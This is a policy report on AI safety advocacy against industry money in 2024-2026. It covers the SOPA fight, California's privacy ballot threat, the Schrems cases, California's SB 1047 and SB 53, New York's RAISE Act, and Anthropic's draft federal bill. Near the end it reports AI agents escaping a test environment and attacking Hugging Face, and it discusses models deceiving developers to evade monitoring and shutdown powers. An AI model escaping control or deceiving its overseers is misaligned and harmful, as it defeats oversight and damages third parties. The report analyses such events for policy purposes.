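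The public evidence from 2026 leans against the idea that industry money strongly deters politicians. Fiefia and Lasher won after taking positions the industry disliked, and some Republicans moved towards slowing AI down while the industry had money available to punish them. Safety groups can now threaten politicians with spending too. By late October, groups sceptical of AI had spent $9 million attacking Republicans.

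Other issues decided the election, which limits what either side can claim. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, credits anger over data centres with helping Democrats to win. That anger may have helped in some places, but Buchanan's 1% makes it an unlikely cause of the national result. The industry's Republicans would have lost even if voters had cared only about the economy. The ballot measures are better evidence of what people think about AI's growth because they dealt with it directly, and committees' money played no reported part in them.

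An unpopular industry also keeps its other advantages. The managers Culpepper studied prevailed through expertise and access, which elections hardly affect, and the 1% figure suggests that voters won't follow the wording of a testing rule for long. Legislators' fear of industry money is also likely to last longest in primaries, where that money has done best. A legislator from a safe district considering sponsoring such a rule has little to worry about in November, but will remember that $15 million was not enough for Bores to win in June.

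## Finding allies and choosing where to fight

Safety groups kept up with the industry's spending in the 2026 elections because they had rich backers of their own. A group without such backers can try to offset a rich opponent by finding allies with money, votes or authority, or by moving the fight to a venue where money matters less.

Mahoney and Baumgartner argue that officials prefer causes with broad backing because they have time to lead on only a few issues and want to pick winnable ones. Friendly officials aren't hard to find. In a survey of lobbyists from the late 1990s, 83% could name a congressional committee that supported them. Getting those officials to spend time on an issue is harder, and they tend to hold back when it is very partisan or gets too much news coverage. The publicity that weakens business in Culpepper's account may therefore also discourage officials from sponsoring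 the advocates' cause.

### How much did advocates add to the defeat of SOPA?

In 2011 Congress considered two bills against online piracy, the Stop Online Piracy Act (SOPA) in the House and the Protect IP Act (PIPA) in the Senate. They would have let the government and copyright owners go to court to cut foreign websites accused of piracy off from American search engines, advertisers and payment companies. Film studios, record companies and broadcasters supported the bills. Google, Facebook, eBay and other internet companies opposed them, as did groups that campaign for an open internet. Software makers were split, according to MapLight's *Entertainment Media Outspends Internet Companies on the Campaigns of Representatives* (2011), and one of their trade associations backed SOPA before reconsidering.

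On 18 January 2012 the English-language Wikipedia closed for a day in protest. Google covered its logo and collected more than seven million signatures. By ProPublica's count, opposition to the bills in Congress rose from 31 members to more than 100 almost overnight. Congressional leaders shelved both bills two days later.

Whether the opponents were underdogs depends on what you count. MapLight's *Sponsors of SOPA Act Pulled In 4 Times as Much in Contributions* compared campaign contributions, and ThinkProgress's *CHART* added up lobbying by the organisations that worked on PIPA. The last two comparisons below come from Fortune's *The secret behind the SOPA defeat* (2012).

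| Measure | Supporters | Opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign gifts to SOPA's 32 sponsors, 2009 to mid-2011 | $1.98m from entertainment | $0.52m from software and internet firms |
| Lobbying by organisations active on PIPA, all issues | At least $64m | At least $12.8m |
| Lobbying in the first nine months of 2011, all issues | $1.3m by the film studios' association | $7.1m by Google |
| Lobbyists at the end of 2011 | 241 for big media firms | 246 for the internet industry |

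The $64 million includes a lot of unrelated lobbying, and the comparison with Google leaves out the studios' own spending. But the two industries had about the same number of lobbyists. Lee Drutman of the Sunlight Foundation told Fortune that the "David and Goliath story" was mostly a myth, which seems right for the companies.

The advocates' part is harder to measure. Boing Boing's *Report shows how the anti-SOPA fight came from the bottom up* (2013) recounts that after the vote collapsed, many Washington commentators said Google or Wikipedia had led the campaign. Benkler, Roberts and colleagues (2013) tested that claim in *Social Mobilization and the Networked Public Sphere* by mapping the online debate over the bills. According to E Pluribus Unum's *Berkman Center maps networked public sphere's role in SOPA/PIPA debate* (2013), they found that small technology news sites, established nonprofits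 and individuals examined the bills early on, and traditional media then amplified their work.

A map of the debate can show who shaped the argument but not who changed votes. The order of events suggests that advocates turned a dispute between two industries into a popular cause, and that the companies then gave it an audience advocates could not have afforded to reach. CNNMoney's *Millions in SOPA lobbying bucks gone to waste* (2012) attributed the bills' defeat to free publicity, but the publicity was free only because the opponents ran some of the world's most visited websites. Google might have settled for an exemption for search engines without the advocates, and the bills would probably have kept most of their support if Google and Wikipedia had not opposed them.

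SOPA's opponents also had the advantage of defending the status quo. A group that wants a new duty on AI developers needs Congress to act, and the duty would apply to the companies with the largest online audiences, among others.

### Baptists and bootleggers

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a less comfortable kind of alliance. Some American states banned Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists supported the ban on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked it because it closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave legislators a reason they could state in public, and the bootleggers could offer money in private, so the two groups never had to meet. Economists now use "Baptists and bootleggers" for any case where moral campaigners and firms that would profit support the same rule.

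Such a pair is stronger than either partner alone, but the two want different versions of the rule. The bootlegger wants a strict ban on legal sales and little effort to catch illegal ones. A Baptist who lets the bootlegger draft the rule could end up with a ban that closes the shops but barely reduces drinking.

### AI companies ask for limits

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down. The four biggest AI developers endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, as Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported. On 30 November he went further. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five parts:

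- risk assessments, including for models that a developer uses only internally;
- testing and audits by government agencies or by outside testers whom the government licenses;
- evaluators who work inside each developer with access like an employee's;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one;
- a power to stop models that are too capable for the safeguards around them.

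Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that the second and fifth parts together come close to requiring a licence to train, because an agency could block a training run as well as a release. OpenAI's leaders published their own call for limits within hours, but it gave government no role and included no means of enforcement.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argued that big developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, but companies that build many small custom models cannot (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). Peltzman's examples from drug regulation and banking support the general point. Sacks would rather discipline AI companies through product liability than through an approval system (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former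 AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

Critics who favour regulation have a related worry. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wants rules but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. Anthropic would keep its lead if every developer slowed down equally.

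In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei replies that Anthropic asked for regulation for years despite accusations of seeking regulatory capture, and that it has tried to put prudence over profit. A company seeking only protection from rivals would have little reason to want some features of the November plan. Stopping a training run would hurt the few companies that train the largest models, including Anthropic. Amodei also thinks that obeying the rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Exempting every small model to satisfy Sacks would leave a gap, because people can download some of them and remove the safeguards.

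### Telling a safety rule from a captured one

Advocates can judge a rule that a company supports by its text, since nobody can observe the company's motives and a good rule is still good if its sponsor profits from it. Four features matter most: who checks the developers, what the government must do to stop a model, whether states can go further, and whether small rivals bear much of the cost. If a company resists an exemption for firms that pose little risk, it probably sees the burden on those firms as an advantage.

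The test can be applied to a 37-page draft bill that Anthropic circulated among congressional offices and Politico published on 16 October 2026. The draft differs sharply from the principles Amodei set out six weeks later.

| Question | October draft | November principles |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks developers? | Outside evaluators who certify themselves and whom the developer may pay | Government agencies or testers they license |
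| How can the government stop a model? | The Commerce Department must persuade a federal court that the danger is foreseeable and imminent | An agency may block a release or a training run through a set procedure |
| Can states go further? | Not on safety disclosure, incident reporting or evaluation | Yes, in most areas |

The draft also set a high threshold for harm. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the danger had to involve more than $1 billion of damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the bipartisan House bill. The draft required the court to weigh the harm a blocking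 order would do to the developer, but not the harm of leaving the model in use. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, expected unlicensed auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding checks.

Sacks attacked the same draft from the other direction. The draft covered models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's frontier AI law (Rijo, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, 2026). Sacks warned that this would eventually catch most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). A fixed threshold does catch more companies as computing gets cheaper. If a training run of that size cost $30 million today and the price halved every year, it would cost less than $1 million in five years. But the draft also contained a revenue test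 of $500 million. If the costly duties apply only to companies above it, most start-ups would escape them.

So critics used "capture" for two opposite faults, a rule too heavy for Anthropic's small rivals and a rule too light on Anthropic. The second charge fits the October draft better. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the harm thresholds came from existing California law and that a power to halt models needs protection against abuse (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). The point about abuse is reasonable, since the administration had already singled out the company, but it isn't a reason to let evaluators certify themselves. Hashim did consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on developers' security and on models that escape containment.

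The November principles do much better on the test, but Anthropic gave up little by publishing them. A bill that a company shows to legislators in private is better evidence of what it will accept, so the next draft Anthropic circulates will be a better guide to its position than either essay.

The dispute also gave some evidence that advocates had influence. Nathan Calvin of Encode said that the draft made him "viscerally angry", and other safety advocates criticised it in public. Within days Cimino promised to revise the wording on state laws. By the end of November, after the Democrats' election victory, Amodei wanted federal law to be mainly a floor that states could build on. The victory may have mattered more than the advocates' criticism, but Cimino's promise came before it. Advocates could apply this pressure because Anthropic's reputation depends partly on their approval, whereas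 Meta would have had less to lose.

### What industry allies deliver

Support from rich allies hasn't yet led to a federal law. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported in September that neither Trump nor Congress was rushing to act. Eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws or real enforcement, only a voluntary accord that the developers had signed at the White House.

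Yandle's bootleggers helped by staying out of sight, but AI executives are in public view. By October, lawmakers and White House officials had come to see these executives as a serious political liability, according to *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026). An unpopular company may help a bill more by quietly choosing not to oppose it than by publicly endorsing it.

Safety groups could also look for allies who bring voters. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for allying with people who worry about jobs, children and data centres. A protest in San Francisco in March 2026 against the race to build advanced AI drew at most a couple of hundred people. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, extinction risk ranked last among concerns about AI in every demographic group. Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, argues that the AI safety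 movement can't match the industry's money and influence unless it allies with groups that have members.

The commentator Anton Leicht objects that a broad movement would stop working on catastrophic risk, which he thinks should be its main concern, and would damage the field's reputation for expertise. His fear is plausible for a bill with several parts, because negotiators trade away the part with the fewest supporters. It is less of a problem when everyone in the coalition wants to stop the same thing, such as preemption.

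### A ballot threat in California

Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, got California legislators to act on data privacy, a subject they had avoided, by drafting a privacy law for the November 2018 ballot. He spent about $3 million, mostly on collecting signatures, and submitted around 629,000 when he needed 366,000. Google, Facebook, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon each gave $200,000 to a committee against the measure, and press reports suggested the industry might spend up to $100 million by the election.

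He was also lucky. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook soon stopped funding the opposition.

California lets sponsors withdraw a ballot measure until about four months before the vote. Mactaggart offered to withdraw his if the legislature passed an acceptable law by 28 June. Both chambers passed one that day with no votes against, and the governor signed it within hours.

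The companies disliked the law but feared the ballot measure more, because it gave people a wider right to sue and the legislature would have found it very hard to amend. Some invented numbers show why they gave way. Suppose the measure would have cost them $1 billion and had a 50% chance of passing even after a $50 million campaign against it. Then

expected cost of fighting = 0.5 × $1,000 million + $50 million = $550 million

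The threat was the companies' only reason to accept a law, and it made any law that cost them less than $550 million worth accepting.

Mactaggart accepted a weaker law to get the deal. The 2018 law let Californians see their data, have it deleted and stop its sale, but they could sue only over certain data breaches. Companies then lobbied to narrow it. In 2020 he proposed a second measure, Proposition 24, which created an enforcement agency and let the legislature make only changes that further the law's purpose. It won 56% of the vote.

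His 2018 budget would fit within this report's limit of $5 million a year for a modestly funded group, though few such groups could spend most of a year's budget on one attempt. An attempt also costs more now. A proposed law needed about 547,000 signatures to get on the 2026 ballot, about 50% more than in 2018, because the requirement depends on turnout in the previous election for governor.

### Max Schrems and the European courts

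Max Schrems was an Austrian law student when he complained to Ireland's data protection regulator in 2013. Edward Snowden had just revealed how American intelligence agencies collected data from internet companies. Schrems argued that Facebook therefore shouldn't send Europeans' data to the United States. The regulator refused to investigate because the European Commission had approved such transfers under an agreement called Safe Harbour.

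Schrems asked an Irish court to review the refusal, and it referred the question to the EU's highest court. In 2015 that court struck down Safe Harbour, which thousands of companies relied on. The Commission negotiated a replacement, Privacy Shield, which the court struck down in 2020 in a second case involving Schrems. The Irish regulator fined Facebook's parent company €1.2 billion in 2023 for continuing its transfers.

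A lobbying budget was of little use to Facebook in court, because the judges had to rule on the question and couldn't shelve it as a legislative committee can. Schrems also relied on strong rights that already existed in EU law, so he didn't have to persuade anybody to pass them.

Schrems's victories showed that one person can defeat a policy, but they changed the law more than company practice. Many companies kept sending data under standard contracts, and in 2023 the Commission approved a third agreement after he had defeated the first two. The EU's General Court upheld it in 2025.

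### AI on the ballot and in court

Common Sense Media, the children's advocacy group, tried Mactaggart's method on AI. In late 2025 it filed a measure on AI and children for California's 2026 ballot, and OpenAI responded with its own. If California voters approve two conflicting measures, the one with more votes prevails, so a company can weaken a threatening measure by proposing a milder one and outspending the original's sponsors. In January 2026 the two sponsors agreed on a single proposal, with independent safety audits and limits on advertising to children, and OpenAI promised at least $10 million for the campaign. Common Sense Media gained a rich backer but gave OpenAI a say in the text. Mactaggart had bargained with legislators who faced a deadline, which gave the companies less control over the terms.

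State attorneys general can be stronger allies in court than any advocacy group. They have investigators, can demand documents, and can sue without the legislature's permission. In October 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware used their authority over charities to impose conditions on OpenAI's restructuring, including protections for its safety committee. A coalition of California nonprofits had pressed for intervention. Attorneys general have since taken OpenAI to court. An advocate can contribute evidence to such a case at little expense, but the attorney general chooses the claims and decides when to settle. Harm to children and misleading marketing fit existing consumer law much better than the risk that a future model escapes control.

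On 12 November 2026 Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in a San Francisco court to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The suit relies on California's law against unfair business practices and cites warnings from the companies' own leaders that AI could threaten humanity.

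California's unfair-competition law lets courts order a company to stop a practice. Private plaintiffs must first show that the practice cost them money or property, but the state's supreme court ruled in 2023 that an organisation can meet this requirement if it diverted staff time to counter the practice. The nonprofits could therefore plausibly get into court. They are much less likely to win a halt, because a judge would have to decide how a whole industry should develop without a statute that sets the limit. American law has no right to be free of catastrophic AI risk comparable to the right Schrems invoked against data transfers.

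The suit could still be useful if it survives the companies' first attempts to have it dismissed, because the plaintiffs could then demand internal documents. Those documents might do for AI what leaked company files did for free tax filing. But a clear ruling that existing law doesn't cover frontier development would help developers in later cases.

### Famous victories are a biased sample

People remember SOPA's opponents, Mactaggart and Schrems because they won. Over the past century, only about one in five proposed initiatives that California cleared for signature gathering reached the ballot, and voters approved about a third of those. The resulting success rate of roughly 7% doesn't count sponsors who, like Mactaggart, withdrew a measure in exchange for a law.

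Campaigns that looked similar have failed. In 2012 Proposition 37, which would have required labels on genetically modified food in California, led comfortably in early polls. Food and seed companies then outspent its supporters by about $46 million to $9 million, and the measure lost by 51% to 49%. Companies can also sponsor ballot measures. In 2020 Uber, Lyft and other firms spent around $200 million on a successful measure to keep treating their drivers as contractors.

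The table lists some of the famous wins alongside losses and partial wins. The third column shows whether the advocates would have got what they wanted if nobody had acted.

| Case | Money | Status quo helped advocates? | Salience | Main allies | Venue | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car safety, 1966 | Nader had almost none | No | High after the spying scandal | Senate subcommittee | Congress | Law still in force |
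| ReadyReturn bill, 2006 | $30,000 against Intuit's far larger budget | No | Low | State controller, unions | State legislature | Bill died; officials revived a small programme |
| SOPA and PIPA, 2012 | Rich companies on both sides | Yes | Very high | Google, Wikipedia | Congress | No similar law for over a decade |
| Food labels, 2012 | $9m against $46m | No | High | Organic food companies | Ballot | Lost |
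| Data transfers, 2013–2020 | One complainant and small donors against Facebook | No | High | EU judges applying existing rights | Courts | Two wins; a third agreement followed |
| California privacy, 2018 | About $3m against at least $1m, with far more in reserve | No | High after Cambridge Analytica | Legislators facing a deadline | Ballot threat | Voters strengthened it in 2020 |
| Free File clause, 2019 | Intuit far ahead | Yes | Rose sharply | ProPublica's reporters | Congress | Ban dropped and not passed since |
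| Direct File, 2024–2025 | Companies far ahead | No | Low | Treasury officials | Federal agency | Closed after two seasons |
| State AI law moratorium, 2025 | Unknown, industry probably ahead | Yes | Moderate | Governors, attorneys general, Senator Blackburn | Senate | Held in Congress; an executive order followed |

The advocates had less money than their opponents in most of the wins as well as the losses, so money alone doesn't distinguish wins from losses. They won all three contests in which they only had to block something. In the other six, they won when a scandal, a deadline or an existing legal right forced officials to decide, and allies in government weren't enough without one of these. Nine chosen cases can't establish a rule, but the pattern gives reason to expect more from the campaign against preemption than from a lawsuit that asks a judge to stop frontier development.

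## What advocates won in California and New York

Without a federal law, the main results of safety advocacy are in the states. Advocates won passage of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which both put duties on frontier developers, despite objections from much of the industry. Both laws are weaker than their supporters first asked for, and California's governor had already vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, in 2024.

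### SB 1047 and the veto

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California an outside group can sponsor a bill by helping a legislator draft it and organising support. The sponsors of SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode (then called Encode Justice) and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on living standards. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also backed the bill, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*.

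The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost above $100 million. It would have worked in stages:

- Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and write a safety protocol that included tests.
- Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm" and keep the results in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. Critical harm meant, for example, mass casualties from a biological weapon or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage.
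- If the risk of such harm was unreasonable, it could not release the model.
- From 2026 an outside auditor had to check the developer's compliance every year.
- The developer had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue for damages. If a violation caused harm or put the public in imminent danger, the fine could reach 10% of the market price of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. Companies that rent out large computing clusters also had to verify their customers' identities.

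This was already a compromise. That spring, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024) analysed an earlier version, which would have created a new state body to oversee developers and required them to certify their compliance under penalty of perjury. In August Wiener dropped the perjury clause, replaced the planned regulator with a nine-member board and limited the attorney general's power to seek fines before anyone had suffered harm. He made several of these changes in response to a letter from Anthropic, which then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though the company wasn't certain.

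OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier models and that a California law would drive companies away. Meta gives away the weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) of many of its models, and the bill would have required it to take reasonable care over some copies that other people had modified. Andreessen Horowitz and many start-up founders said this requirement would end the open release of models. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, supported the bill. Eight Democratic members of Congress from California asked the governor to veto it, including Zoe Lofgren, who had sponsored the bills to protect Free File.

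California's lobbying reports don't show what the companies spent on this fight, because they list the bills a company worked on but give only one spending total for all of them.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him and said the bill would have stifled innovation. Newsom instead wrote that the bill could give people a "false sense of security" because it covered only large, expensive models, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Senator Scott Wiener replied that the veto left developers with no binding restrictions, since voluntary commitments can't be enforced.

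The stated reasons are unlikely to be the whole explanation. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations, applies its main duties to even fewer companies and also takes no account of the setting in which people use a model. SB 53 leaves out the earlier bill's ban on releasing a dangerous model, yearly audits and suits for damages, the provisions most of the industry had fought.

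### How a panel of experts changed the politics

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that he had asked a group of experts to advise the state. One of its three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill. According to KALW's *California proposes recommendations for AI legislation* (2025), the group's draft in March 2025 recommended that lawmakers consider disclosure of risks, independent evaluation of models, protection for whistleblowers, and a system for informing the government of harmful models. The group published the final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), in June.

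Wiener already had a smaller bill in progress, SB 53, which dealt with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Three weeks after the final report, he added transparency duties for the largest developers. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he credited the governor's experts with the idea. To veto the bill, Newsom would now have had to reject advice he had commissioned. Companies also found it harder to call the bill extreme because one of SB 1047's best-known critics had helped lead the expert group.

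The sponsors this time were Encode, Economic Security California Action and the Secure AI Project. They still had to give up a lot. The official analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) calls the bill "very light-touch" and lists what Wiener removed to meet opponents' concerns, including:

- independent audits, which would have started only in 2030;
- nine-tenths of the maximum fine, which fell from $10 million to $1 million;
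- developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million, who now face only a basic reporting duty;
- contractors, who lost protection as whistleblowers;
- the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers.

The loss of outside audits is the most telling of the cuts, because the governor's expert panel had recommended independent evaluation. The panel's report made the bill more respectable, but the audits were cut anyway. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), an article in the San Francisco Public Press, attributed the cuts to lobbying by the technology industry.

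Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law mainly requires a large developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The state doesn't set the framework's content, and the developer may rewrite it if the developer publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. With each new model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how far outsiders took part in them. It must also send the state's emergency office regular confidential summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

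### What the developers said about SB 53

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company argued that the bill would legally require what it and other developers already did, which would stop competitors from cutting back on safety to move faster.

OpenAI didn't formally oppose the bill. In August it had written to Newsom asking California to treat developers as compliant if they had signed the EU's code of practice or a testing agreement with the federal government. The final law adopts a small part of this: the emergency office may designate federal rules that meet certain conditions. Meta called SB 53 a step towards balanced regulation, with room for improvement, while setting up a super PAC for California elections. Google and xAI seem to have taken no public positions of their own.

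Most of the open opposition came from trade groups. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless Wiener amended it further, though the committee noted that some groups may not have had time to react to the latest cuts. This arrangement suits a developer that wants a weaker bill but doesn't want to be seen fighting safety rules. It also means that a company's public statements are a poor guide to what its lobbyists asked for.

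### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before California finished SB 53. Assembly member Alex Bores, who later ran for Congress, and Senator Andrew Gounardes wrote the bill. They had already cut yearly audits and whistleblower protection from their first draft. But the bill still prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as SB 1047 had. It set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, the same as SB 1047's for a model that cost $100 million to train.

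Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, criticised this version as too broad and worried about its effect on smaller companies. The trade groups and Andreessen Horowitz wanted a veto.

In New York, a governor can sign a bill on condition that the legislature amends it early the next year, which gives the governor great power over the text. Kathy Hochul had until the end of December to act on the bill. According to press reports, she first proposed to replace almost all of its text with that of SB 53. The bill's sponsors won back some of their terms. Hochul signed on those conditions in December, and the legislature passed the amendments in 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result while asking for a federal law.

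New York kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California's SB 53 generally allows 15 days. New York also created an office in its Department of Financial Services, funded by fees on developers, that will oversee developers and can write rules. California has no equivalent. But New York dropped the ban on risky releases and cut the fines by 90%.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that Newsom had recommended the law to other states as a blueprint. SB 53 helped New York's advocates by making a signature more likely, because Hochul could point to a law that developers were already preparing to obey. But it also gave the industry a weaker text to ask for. If New York had finished first, the bargaining might have started from New York's stronger bill.

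### The bills side by side

In the table, the marks in the SB 53 column compare that bill with SB 1047. The marks in the last column compare New York's final law with the version its legislature passed in June 2025.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (California law) | RAISE Act as passed | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plans | Detailed protocol before training; ability to shut down | Weakened: published framework, contents up to the developer; shutdown dropped | Written protocol before release | Weakened: framework like SB 53's |
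| Testing | Repeatable tests; yearly outside audit; no release if risk is unreasonable | Weakened: summaries of the developer's own assessments; audit and ban dropped | Repeatable tests; no release if risk is unreasonable | Weakened: summaries of assessments; ban dropped |
| Incident reporting | 72 hours | Weakened: 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | Kept |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Weakened: employees who work on safety risks | None | None |
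| Liability | State can sue for damages and court orders | Dropped: fines only | Fines and court orders; no private suits | Weakened: fines for missing or false reports |
| Maximum fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | Weakened: $1m per violation | $10m, then $30m | Weakened: $1m, then $3m |
| Who is covered | Models above 10^26 operations and $100m | Weakened: same operations, but full duties only above $500m revenue | Developers that spent over $100m on compute | Weakened: threshold of $500m revenue |

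For a model that cost $1 billion to train, SB 1047's fine for a first violation could have reached $100 million, a hundred times SB 53's limit. But that fine would have applied only if the violation caused harm or an imminent threat. Under SB 53, the state can fine a large developer for a missing report, a misleading statement or a broken promise, even if nobody gets hurt.

### The first year of enforcement

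SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its first public test came in February, when the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating it with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting deceptively, which the company had not put in place. OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was "confident in our compliance". It said the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also act on its own for long periods, and that the wording had been unclear.

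The dispute shows a weakness in a law that makes companies keep their own promises. A developer with a precise framework can be held to more than one with a vague framework, so the safest course for its lawyers is to remove detail at the next revision. But a small watchdog could make the accusation just by reading two public documents, and before 2026 the same discrepancy would have embarrassed the company without any legal consequence. California does not appear to have fined anyone under the law so far.

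SB 53 exempts incident reports and internal risk assessments from California's public records law, so advocates can see little of them. The state's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature an anonymized summary each year, but the first is not due until January 2027. New York's law is due to take effect that month, so it has no track record yet.

The largest case was brought under laws other than SB 53. In July 2026 hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and spent about two and a half days attacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of the escape and learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it. Bonta wants a court to order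 OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major developer has found. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with little more than public material (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*).

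The complaint's title page cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, which are both much older than SB 53. One reason for using older laws may be that SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or injury. A third category requires harm from a catastrophic risk, at a threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, which Anthropic's draft federal bill later adopted. The Hugging Face attack apparently caused none of these harms.

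It might still fit the fourth category, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but the state would have to show that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk and did not occur in an evaluation designed to provoke it. SB 1047 would have covered a model that acted on its own without a user's request, if this demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. Earlier drafts of SB 53 were also broader, but Wiener narrowed several categories to cases of actual harm in the last round of cuts. The best-known AI incident in the country came ten months later and was at best a borderline case under the law.

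### California comes back for more

The attack and others like it also prompted Newsom to appoint four experts in September 2026 to recommend changes to the state's AI laws. Their recommendations came out on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the experts recommended that the state set minimum standards itself and require independent testing throughout a model's training and use. They also recommended letting officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and capping the use of AI systems to design their own successors.

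Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) adds details that read like a list of what SB 53 had lost:

| | Vetoed in 2024 | In SB 53 | Recommended in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside checks | Yearly audit | None required | Testing by auditors whom the state licenses |
| Shutdown | Developer must be able to | No duty | Developer must be able to, and the state can order it |
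| Critical incidents | 72 hours | Usually 15 days | 48 hours |
| Contractors as whistleblowers | Protected | Not protected | Protected |

The plan goes further on shutdowns and reporting times than the bill Newsom vetoed. It would also consider letting officials choose which auditor examines each developer. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers, who can decline to work with them again.

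Recommending a policy carries much less political risk for a governor than signing it into law. Newsom, who is widely expected to run for president, leaves office in January, so he won't have to sign or veto these ideas himself. His successor, Xavier Becerra, will make that choice, and has promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. On 7 December legislators introduced the first bills, which include a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI and emergency shutdown plans (KTVU, *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills*, 2026). One of them, the Assure Act, would place outside safety auditors in the major AI companies and extend the state's rules to more developers (Washenko, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*, 2026).

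Anthropic said it was encouraged by the November recommendations on independent evaluation. Neither that statement nor Becerra's promise has faced the pressure that SB 53 faced in its last weeks, when the bill lost its audit requirement.

### Real duties, or what companies already did?

An optimist could say that a few small groups put binding duties on some of the richest companies in the world, while a sceptic could say that the industry blocked everything that would have changed its behaviour and let the states enact the rest.

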